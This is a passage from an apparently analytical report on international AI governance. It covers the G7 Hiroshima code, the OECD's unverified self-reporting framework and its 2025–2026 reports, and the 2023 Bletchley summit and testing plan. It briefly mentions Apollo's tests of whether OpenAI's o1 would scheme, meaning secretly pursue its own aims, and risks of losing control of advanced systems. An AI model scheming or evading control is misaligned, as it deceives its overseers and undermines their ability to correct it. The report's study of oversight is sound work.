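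The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, before and after release. They also saw a need for G7 members to coordinate their approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. They would draw on existing work and cooperate voluntarily with developers and independent experts. Sources named in the statement include the Hiroshima reporting framework, an international network of government bodies that evaluate advanced AI, the OECD's working party on AI governance, and the main standards organisations.

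One option in the statement is a high-level group to connect the parts of the G7 that deal with AI. Four groups already handle related issues: one on digital policy, one made up of national cybersecurity agencies, one of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and one under the foreign ministries. A group that coordinated them could respond faster to a sudden development in AI. It would be a much smaller step than Canada's board because it would coordinate officials rather than test models. The ministers did not decide to create it.

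France and Canada went further on 9 November, when they signed a declaration in Paris with Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and several civil society groups. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Hiroshima process among the efforts that laid the groundwork.

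Several of the declaration's promises are more definite than anything in the Hiroshima code. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that others can compare them. They also committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, with independent outside evaluation. The declaration is still open to new signatories, but five of the G7 countries were not among the first.

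## Who monitors the Hiroshima code, and what have organisations reported?

The OECD's monitoring of the Hiroshima code is limited to collecting and publishing organisations' own accounts of how they follow it. Organisations give these accounts in a questionnaire called the reporting framework, and the OECD does not check whether their answers are true. Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025. Another 35 reports had followed by the end of November 2026, including new ones from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

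### How the framework came about

In the Trento Declaration, adopted in Italy on 15 March 2024, the G7's digital ministers promised to monitor the code. Their working group then asked the OECD to find a suitable way to do this, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft questionnaire between 19 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations in ten countries responded, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*.

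The OECD launched the finished version of the framework on 7 February 2025, in connection with the AI Action Summit in Paris, and set 15 April as the deadline for the first reports. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that had committed to take part. Twelve of them reported by 23 April, and the thirteenth, Amazon, reported at the end of October.

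At an event in November 2025, an official from Japan's communications ministry explained that governments wanted companies to observe the code in practice, and that public reports would give users, markets and policymakers access to information about safety (University of Tokyo, 2026). In other words, public reporting was meant to serve some of the purposes of legal inspections. This can work only if readers can tell a careful developer from a careless one.

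### What the questionnaire covers

The original questionnaire had 39 questions under seven themes. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* links each theme to some of the code's 11 actions.

| Theme | Questions | Actions in the code | One of the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Testing before release |
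| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Access to model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Sources of training data |
| Organisational governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Sharing information about incidents |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | Labels and watermarks |
| Research and investment | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | Research on safety and bias |
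| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Digital literacy |

Only one question, on the use of incident reports, had a yes-or-no answer box. The others were open-ended, and the OECD set no minimum or maximum length for answers. Some questions covered several topics. The security question, for instance, had five parts, from cybersecurity assessments to programmes for detecting insider threats.

On its form, the OECD asked whether organisations provide information about the sources of their training data, which was more specific than the code. The G7 supported "appropriate transparency of training datasets" in its guiding principles, but in the code's eleventh action it listed transparency only as one of the measures developers could take. An organisation that publishes nothing about its data could say so and still complete the form.

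### Who can report, and what does the OECD check?

An organisation can report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. The OECD does not name any excluded countries, but companies based in China, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not eligible because China meets none of these conditions. China's support for the G20 AI Principles did not make it an adherent to the Recommendation. It is less clear whether a Chinese company could report through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore, because the rules do not define "based", and none appears to have tried.

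The conditions also exclude companies from some countries that support the Hiroshima process. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), counted 13 members of the Friends Group whose organisations could not report, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Three others, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, are EU members, and the researchers were unsure whether the EU's own adherence to the Recommendation might qualify them.

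For organisations that are eligible, the procedure is simple:

1. The organisation answers every question and confirms that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. It may answer "not applicable".
2. The OECD's staff check that it is based in an eligible country, that it has left no question blank, and that its links and other supporting material are accessible.
3. The OECD publishes the answers in full. It may ask for further information that it keeps private, or for an extra report before the next one is due.
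4. If the organisation has also committed itself to the code, the OECD displays its name and logo under a label called the HAIP Brand.
5. The organisation reports again within 12 months.

The OECD says its staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". A company could describe a safety test it never carried out, and its report would pass all the checks. The OECD also warns readers that the label is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

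The OECD may remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand page if the organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible country, goes more than a year without reporting, or does not respond in time to a request for an extra report. It may also remove an organisation that knowingly gave inaccurate information or acted in a way that does not match its report.

This last ground is the only one that concerns how organisations behave, and it is hard to see how it would work. The OECD does not look for mismatches between what organisations say and what they do. Its published rules also do not cover how a journalist or former employee could report one, or who would decide the case.

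### The first round of reports

Counts for the first round of reporting range from 19 to 25 because organisations kept submitting reports throughout 2025, as the dates in the OECD's public list show.

| Number of reports | Published by | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Late April 2025 | The OECD's first announcement; University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of these organisations |
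| 20 | 28 May 2025 | The OECD's analysis of September 2025 |
| 24 | 18 November 2025 | The Brookings study |
| 25 | 29 December 2025 | The total for the year |

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the September analysis as covering all 25 reports, but five of those reports came out after the analysis.

The participants included OpenAI, Google and Japan's large telecommunications companies, but also a preparatory school in South Korea and a Romanian business with fewer than ten employees, which was the first to report. The OECD could accept them all because its definition of "advanced AI systems" was much broader than the G7's and would fit almost any AI system. This made the framework more inclusive, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how many developers of the most powerful models follow the code.

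The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses the first 20 reports. The organisation summarised the results in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, and had given a preview based on 19 reports in the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. The main findings under each theme were:

- Risk identification: organisations combined measurements with expert judgement, and many used red-teaming or AI tools to test their systems. Larger companies tended to consider risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on their own sector. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which they would add safeguards.
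- Risk management and security: participants described several layers of protection, such as filtering training data, adjusting the model, moderating its output and releasing it in stages.
- Transparency: companies with products for consumers often published documents about their models. Those selling to other businesses mostly gave such information to clients privately, often in contracts. Openness about training data varied widely.
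- Governance and incidents: most organisations had added AI to their existing risk management or created separate structures for it, in some cases with oversight by the board. Several published updates on incidents or exchanged information about threats.
- Provenance: most told users when they were dealing with AI, but only a few large companies had adopted watermarks or similar techniques.
- Research: participants reported internal safety laboratories, open-source tools and joint projects with universities.
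- Global interests: examples included tools for diagnosing tuberculosis and courses in digital skills.

Some developers had gone further than governments asked by setting thresholds, though the G7 set none in the code. But more than a year after the G7 published the code, most participants had done little about the technical part of its seventh action, such as watermarking.

In a press release, the OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. This may be true, but the OECD had not verified the developers' reports, so they cannot establish it. The OECD also found that investment in safety research was growing, but there had been only one round of reports, so it had no earlier figures from the framework for comparison.

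In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that the reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured questionnaire. He also noted that participants often referred to EU legislation. Some of the reported practices are therefore probably due more to binding European rules than to the code.

### Why organisations took part

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly Japanese companies but also four American ones. They also held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025 for a wider group of people interested in the framework. They described the results in the OECD article *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, which has the same main title as the later Brookings study.

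Companies wrote for different readers. Some wanted to show governments and international bodies that they supported global norms or were ready for future regulation. Others hoped to reassure business clients about who was responsible for which risks. A few had the general public in mind, including students looking for jobs.

Many of those interviewed valued the preparation as much as the published report. Departments had to talk to each other, agree on what terms meant and settle who was responsible for what. A company could get the same benefit from any serious internal review, but the framework adds a deadline and the knowledge that outsiders will see the result.

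Interviewees were unsure how much to disclose, whether to write about particular models or company policy, and whether to answer as a developer or as a "deployer", an organisation that puts AI systems to use. The researchers also saw an advantage in this vagueness, because it let companies with small or specialised models take part.

The strongest disagreement was about the researchers' draft system for rating the reports. Several people at the Tokyo meeting objected that it would discourage participation and reward companies for looking good. They had a point, because as long as nobody checks the answers, a company that admits a weakness would score worse than one that keeps quiet about it.

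But Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong practices gains little reputation from reporting them if readers cannot see that those practices are better than a competitor's. They add that companies may resist comparison because it could expose their own gaps. A score based on unchecked answers would be a poor solution, but independent checks on a few important answers would deal with both problems.

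The Tokyo researchers instead proposed that each organisation name its intended readers and that the OECD provide a shared glossary. They also suggested a logo for participants and an annual summit. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), which helps companies prepare their reports, advises them to be honest about their current situation and keep improving rather than aim for perfect compliance.

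### The Brookings study

Bogen and colleagues wrote the most critical study so far, which Brookings published in January 2026 in partnership with the Center for Democracy and Technology, another American research organisation. They read all 24 reports available at the time, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed the framework, worked for AI companies or represented civil society. Unlike the Tokyo team, they sought out people who had not submitted a report.

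The researchers recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers do not represent the AI industry or any other defined group. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. Brookings says that donations did not influence the findings, which are not favourable to large companies.

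Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom reported, although all three countries belong to the G7.

The shortest report, by a small German consultancy called Data Privacy and AI, was nine pages, and the longest, by Microsoft, was 60. Length was a poor measure of content. For example, TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, submitted 43 pages but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other websites, and a similar share answered some questions by referring to their own earlier answers.

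These differences made the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest combined the two or took another approach. For example, a reader comparing how well two companies tested their models might find that one report described a particular model while the other described a company committee.

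The researchers also found little evidence for the companies' claims. Many companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark results or other figures showing how well these had worked. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were still trying out.

Bogen and colleagues blame some of this on the questions. Many amounted to asking whether an organisation did something, and companies replied that they did. On privacy, for example, participants confirmed that they had policies but wrote little about how they removed personal details from training data.

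They also blame companies. Some leading model developers had the staff to answer in detail but relied on documents they had already published and stayed vague about how their policies worked in practice. Smaller organisations tended to answer more directly, perhaps because they had fewer documents to link to. Some of them also used the report to advertise their expertise.

Awareness was another weakness. About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had submitted a report. The paper suggested giving companies a stronger reason to take part, for instance by having governments count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems.

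### What two companies wrote about testing

The code's first action includes testing systems before release. In the original questionnaire, the OECD asked organisations to describe how they test a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". Two leading developers gave very different replies in April 2025.

Anthropic (2025) answered in one sentence, which referred readers to a section of its website on internal and external risk assessments. Most of its ten-page report took the same form. The linked page may be detailed, but Anthropic can change it at any time, so someone who opens the report in late 2026 may not see what the company was reporting in April 2025. The OECD's checks do not prevent this, because Anthropic left no question blank and the OECD only needs to confirm that the link is accessible.

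OpenAI answered the same question in several paragraphs in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It said it uses both people and automated tools for red-teaming. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. For several months, the testers had access to versions of the model at different stages of training.

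OpenAI also reported that the American and British government AI safety institutes and the independent organisations METR and Apollo had tested its models. For details, it referred readers to its "system cards", the documents it publishes about individual models. One of these covers Apollo's tests of whether its o1 model would scheme, meaning secretly pursue aims of its own.

In its answer, OpenAI states who tested the models and roughly on what scale, and readers can seek confirmation from the organisations it names. The answer omits which tests GPT-4o failed, what OpenAI changed as a result, and what result would have stopped the launch.

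Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI said that if it rates a model's dangerous capabilities as "High", it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it releases the model. If it rates them as "Critical", it must have such safeguards before developing the model further. These requirements are firmer than anything in the code, but OpenAI itself decides the rating and what counts as sufficient.

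A business choosing between the two companies would learn more about testing from OpenAI's report, because Anthropic had put its information elsewhere. The difference between the reports is not evidence that OpenAI tested more thoroughly.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, the day before the G7's digital ministers met there. It had tested the questionnaire with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). The seven themes are the same, but some questions are different.

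| Criticism of the first version | Response in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Answers are hard to compare | Several questions combine boxes to tick with space for an explanation |
| Organisations do not know which role to answer in | They select one or more roles: model developer, application developer or deployer |
| The form is too demanding for small businesses | A simpler, more structured form, with questions suited to each role |
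| The questions lag behind the technology | New questions about AI agents |
| Readers learn little about the methods used | Organisations can name tools and metrics from an OECD catalogue |
| Nobody verifies the answers | No change |
| Companies in some Friends Group countries cannot take part | No change announced |

The tick boxes are probably the most useful change. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that readers can now see how many participants report a certain practice as well as how each one carries it out. With the old free-text answers, somebody had to read every report and decide whether a vague paragraph counted as a yes.

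But ticking a box takes less effort than writing a paragraph, and a false tick is no easier to detect than a false description. Naming a tool from the catalogue is more informative because an expert can judge whether the tool suits the task, but the name does not show what the organisation found when it used the tool.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published a guide for newcomers that presents common features and good examples from the first reports. This should help small companies, which often lack specialists in AI policy. It could also lead them to copy the guide's descriptions of good practice, and without outside checks, readers would struggle to tell whether a company had adopted a practice or only copied its description.

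### The 2026 reports

Between June and September 2026, 31 organisations submitted reports under version 2.0, and the OECD published them together on 2 October. Sixteen of the 31, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, had also reported in 2025. Reports from four more organisations, all small, were published in November.

France had no reports in 2025 but had nine of the 31, more than any other country, probably because it promoted the new version during its G7 presidency. Japan had seven, the United States six and Canada four, while Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania and South Korea had one each. Italy and the United Kingdom still had none.

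Cohere, a Canadian company, was the best-known developer of large models among the newcomers. Many of the others mainly apply AI to a particular business. They include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Jus Mundi, which offers tools for legal research. The OECD has therefore reached beyond the developers for whom the G7 wrote the code.

### What they reported about AI agents

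AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's databases, with limited human supervision. The code mentions tool use only briefly, in its list of risks to test for, so the new questions fill a gap. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, from 1 December 2026, gives the first results.

Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Some have only a handful for internal research, while others have built them into thousands of product releases. The uses include customer service, healthcare and online marketplaces. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 described how they manage those risks over a system's life.

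Only eight of the 26 described assessing the whole system as well as the model. They look at which tools an agent can use, what data and memory it can reach, which other systems it connects to and what work it supports. This matters because a model's surroundings largely determine how much damage it can do. A model that only drafts emails is fairly harmless, but with access to a mailbox and a payment system it could leak a contract or pay a fraudulent invoice.

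Size was not decisive, since one of the eight has fewer than ten employees. It checks each AI tool for "what it could do without human action". The total may be low partly because some companies assess whole systems but didn't mention it. However, these companies volunteered and knew that the OECD would publish their answers, so the share among all companies that use agents could well be lower.

### Who did not report

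Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have not reported in either year, although both are American and therefore eligible. Neither had promised to use version 2.0. Mistral AI, the leading French developer of large models, made that promise but had not reported by the end of November. Amazon had not submitted a second report by then either.

The OECD's announcement in May listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. The Japanese ministry put the number at 57. By the end of November, only about 20 of those on the OECD's list, fewer than two in five, had reported. Capgemini, SoftBank and Zalando were among those that had not. About ten of the 31 reports came from organisations that were not on the list, such as Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT, so the total overstates how many pledges were kept.

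This is a much worse result than in 2025, when 12 of the 13 companies that committed at the launch reported roughly on time. Those 13 were mostly large companies with staff who handle this kind of work, whereas the 2026 list included many small French firms. That difference cannot be the whole explanation, since Amazon and SoftBank have plenty of staff.

Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by the end of November 2026. By then, all nine had gone more than 12 months without a new report, which is one of the OECD's grounds for removal from the HAIP Brand page. They include Amazon, SoftBank, the Israeli language model developer AI21 and its Japanese counterpart Preferred Networks. Their old reports were still on the OECD's public list.

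Some of them may simply be late. The OECD set a deadline of 1 September for reports to be included in its next analysis, but has since extended it to 15 January 2027.

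## What did governments agree to at Bletchley?

At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the danger together and to meet again in 2024, but adopted no binding rules. A smaller group, which did not include China, also made a plan for governments to test new models.

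### Why Britain called a summit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, shortly before he met President Joe Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited the experts' statement on extinction, published the week before. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street that May.

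Sunak also hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). A few days later, Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) previewed a speech in which he would make the same case to technology leaders. The summit did not produce a regulator or a research centre.

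Sunak (2023) explained his reasoning most fully in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October. He argued that only the organisations building AI were testing its safety, that they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that competition pushed them to move fast. He said only governments could properly assess the risks to national security, so Britain would set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Other countries had to be involved too, he argued, because AI crosses borders.

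He thought humanity was very unlikely to lose control of AI, and told people not to lose sleep over it. But he thought the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act despite the uncertainty.

### The agenda and the guest list

In September the government set five objectives for the summit. It wanted a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international cooperation, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research and examples of AI being used for good.

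The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) focused on two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The second was losing control of advanced systems that people would want to follow their values and intentions. Officials accepted that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate and automate jobs on a large scale. They thought national governments and existing international efforts could best deal with these problems, and listed the Hiroshima AI Process among those efforts.

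This was a reasonable way to divide the work, since a two-day meeting cannot cover everything. It also made the harms people had already experienced a minor part of the programme, although one of the eight roundtables on the first day dealt with AI's effects on society.

Officials planned for about 100 participants, but about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society came. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". The declaration did include the word "catastrophic".

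### The dispute over inviting China

British officials first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", according to the Financial Times, and then invited China. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. The invitation came soon after news emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*.

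Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She also argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*.

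Part of the case for inviting China was that it had few other places to discuss AI safety with Western governments. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recorded the view that the summit might be the only chance to include China productively, because the G7 and the OECD would probably leave it out and the United Nations might struggle to make progress.

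China accepted its invitation, but two days before the summit its attendance was still in doubt. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) attributed this partly to new US limits on exports of advanced AI chips. President Xi Jinping had presented China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed such barriers, a day after the US tightened the limits.

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended the summit, and China joined the declaration. Wu spoke on the same stage as the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and called for collaboration to reduce unintended harms from frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). On the second day, Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. But his ministry later said he had been at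 the ministerial meeting, The Japan Times (2023) reported.

Truss's objection would have carried more weight against a treaty, because the declaration contains hardly anything that China or any other country could break. Britain therefore risked little by including China, but it got little more than China's agreement that the dangers exist and are worth discussing.

### From general aims to "catastrophic" harm

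*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the benefits of AI. The governments affirm that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and hope to use it for public services, food security, science, clean energy and the climate.

The governments also accept that AI poses significant everyday risks in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice, where it is already in use. They say the issues that need attention include human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and deceptive content. They call all of these "critically important", but mostly welcome other international bodies' work on them and add no programme of their own.

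The declaration's fourth paragraph defines frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models". The definition also covers some narrow systems, which might include a specialised model for designing biological molecules. In a discussion paper published before the summit, the UK government gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples of frontier AI.

The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the category grows every year and now includes many cheap and ordinary models. If it means whenever the declaration is read, the category always contains just a few leading models, and a model can drop out without becoming any less dangerous. The governments did not specify which they meant, though this matters far less in a declaration than it would in a law.

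The governments distinguish two sources of danger. One is "intentional misuse", in which someone uses a model to do harm, for example by having it write code for an attack on a hospital's computers. The other is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", in which nobody means any harm but the system does something people didn't intend. Both are hard to guard against, partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

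The governments were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier AI may amplify disinformation. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) reports that participants in the roundtable on misuse thought GPT-4 and similar models made attacks only "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people, but expected the risk to grow as models improved.

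In the declaration's best-known sentence, the governments recognise the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They do not define a catastrophe, estimate how likely one is or mention extinction. Even so, the United States, China and the European Union jointly accepted a concern that had come mainly from researchers and company executives a few months earlier.

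### The two-part agenda

The first part of the agenda is to identify risks that concern all the governments, build a shared scientific understanding of those risks based on evidence, and keep it up to date as models become more capable.

The second part is about policy. Each government will build its own "risk-based policies", work with the others where appropriate, and accept that their approaches may differ. The governments also mention more openness from developers, ways to measure and test models, and public sector expertise. Elsewhere, they recognise that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

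Like the Hiroshima code, this wording had to suit the European Union and the United States, but it also had to suit China, which had its own rules. Each could carry out the second part by continuing what it was already doing.

### What governments resolved and what they encouraged

The verbs show how much the governments were willing to promise.

| Verb | Whom or what it concerns | Substance |
|---|---|---|
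| Resolve | Governments | Cooperate on frontier risks, support a network of safety research and keep up a global dialogue |
| Affirm | Frontier developers | They have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing |
| Encourage | "All relevant actors", chiefly developers | Be open and accountable about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities |
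| Welcome | Other international efforts | Work on AI's potential impact in existing forums |
| Note | Common principles and codes of conduct | Cooperation on them is relevant "where appropriate" |

"Resolve" is the strongest of these verbs, and the governments use it only for their own cooperation, not for regulating anybody. The request to companies is weaker still because it concerns plans. A developer could publish a poor plan for handling dangerous capabilities and still have done what the governments encouraged.

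The declaration also lacks most of the machinery that would make it possible to check on anyone:

- The only date for future action is a meeting in 2024.
- There is no threshold, such as a test score or an amount of computing power, at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.
- There is no secretariat to collect reports or remind governments of their promises, so follow-up depended on whichever country hosted the next summit.
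- No person or body gains the power to delay or stop a release.

The governments may have expected detailed guidance for companies to come from elsewhere. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants expected the Hiroshima principles and code, then three days old, to set a baseline for frontier AI developers. But the code doesn't set a release threshold either.

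### Who took part

The 28 countries included all seven G7 members, as well as China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Three were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two were Latin American (Brazil and Chile). Russia was not included.

New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU. In the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the responsible minister, Judith Collins, stressed productivity, innovation and economic development. Her emphasis shows that a government could support the declaration without being especially worried about catastrophe.

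### The scientific report

On the second day, the countries agreed to support a report on the state of the science of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. According to the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), leading academics would help Bengio, a panel with members from the participating countries would advise him, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The paper lists the same countries as the declaration, plus Mexico.

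The report was to summarise existing research and identify gaps, without recommending policies. Leaving out recommendations made the report easier to accept for governments that disagreed about regulation, but it also allowed a government to endorse the findings without acting on them.

Sunak had taken the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments. The new project had a lighter structure, in which one government chose the chair and supplied the staff. But it put a named person in charge of the first half of the declaration's agenda and set the next summit as the deadline.

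### The plan to test models

The other agreement of 2 November was about testing, and far fewer countries joined it. The UK government's *Safety Testing: Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes* (2023) lists the participants.

| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Governments | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union |
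| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI |

Eighteen of the 28 countries behind the declaration, including China, India, Brazil and the Gulf states, did not join the testing plan, though the EU took part on behalf of its members. No Chinese company took part, and China's ministry declined to say why the country had not joined. Testing can involve secrets about weapons and computer security, so the United States and China seem unlikely to share results even if China joined.

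Under the plan, governments accept a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries. These tests should happen before and after release and cover national security, public safety and harm to society. Governments also plan to invest in testing, develop common methods and share results when it is safe to do so.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. The joint statement is more cautious. In it, governments "plan" to act "depending on their circumstances", and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding. In the chair's summary, Britain reported that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The joint statement does not explicitly promise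 access or set out what should happen if a model does badly.

It was still the most practical result of the summit. At the same time, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. The United States announced its own institute. For the first time, public bodies in the two countries had the job of examining frontier models, though they depended on the voluntary cooperation of the companies that owned the models.

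At Britain's prompting, seven companies published their safety policies on 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Around the same time, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for a programme on responsible AI in Africa.

### Criticism over workers and present harms

Complaints about the summit's scope began weeks before it opened, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the main American union federation, published an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, which represents most British trade unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that concentrated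 on speculative risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*).

Their examples were an algorithm that gets someone fired and a lender that profiles people unfairly by postcode, both more ordinary than a rogue AI. In the full letter, which the TUC published, they also argued that tackling such problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

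The organisers had several answers. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, blamed the small venue for the limit of 100 places, according to Verdict. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) describes 24 events at which other people could contribute. Some of them raised bias, disinformation and the effect on jobs. Officials listed business, charities, the media and researchers among the groups that ministers had met at these events, but did not mention unions.

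According to the chair's summary, issued after the summit, participants wanted governments to tackle present harms with the same energy as frontier risks. The declaration only partly reflects this. Its third paragraph covers bias, privacy and human rights, which answers the charge that governments ignored present harms altogether. But the critics were right that it neglects workers, since employment appears only in a list of fields that use AI and the text does not mention workers or unions.

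### Criticism over the lack of binding rules

Amnesty International (2023) wanted the summit to avoid "alarmist narratives" and bring governments closer to regulation centred on human rights. The Morning Star, a left-wing British newspaper, reported that unions and other experts made a similar complaint about Sunak's domestic policy, accusing him of a "false dichotomy" between regulation and the economy.

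Sunak replied that Britain should not "rush to regulate". He wanted to encourage innovation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This is a fair argument against detailed technical standards, which might have been out of date within a year. It is much weaker against a simple duty to let government testers examine a model before release, because such a law would be meant to improve understanding. It does not apply to automated hiring or lending, where the harms were already familiar.

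Many people at the summit wanted to go further than the declaration. At the roundtable on developers, which Britain's technology secretary chaired, participants concluded that company policies were a baseline and could not replace government standards and regulation. Those discussing loss of control raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development, but noted that a pause would work only if governments could stop others from evading it.

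The chair's summary lists further ideas from the two days:

- giving existing voluntary commitments a legal or regulatory basis in due course
- presuming in some circumstances that a model is dangerous until someone has proved it safe, so that it has to pass "gates" before release
- letting governments test models early in training
- setting standards for how often a model may fail or behave unexpectedly
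- requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure

Participants also debated open models, which anyone can download. These help researchers and make the technology more transparent, but a developer cannot recall a dangerous one after releasing it.

Any of the first three ideas would have filled a large gap in the declaration. None had the agreement of all 28 countries, and the participants put them off until the next summits, in South Korea and France.

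## What became of the Bletchley agenda?

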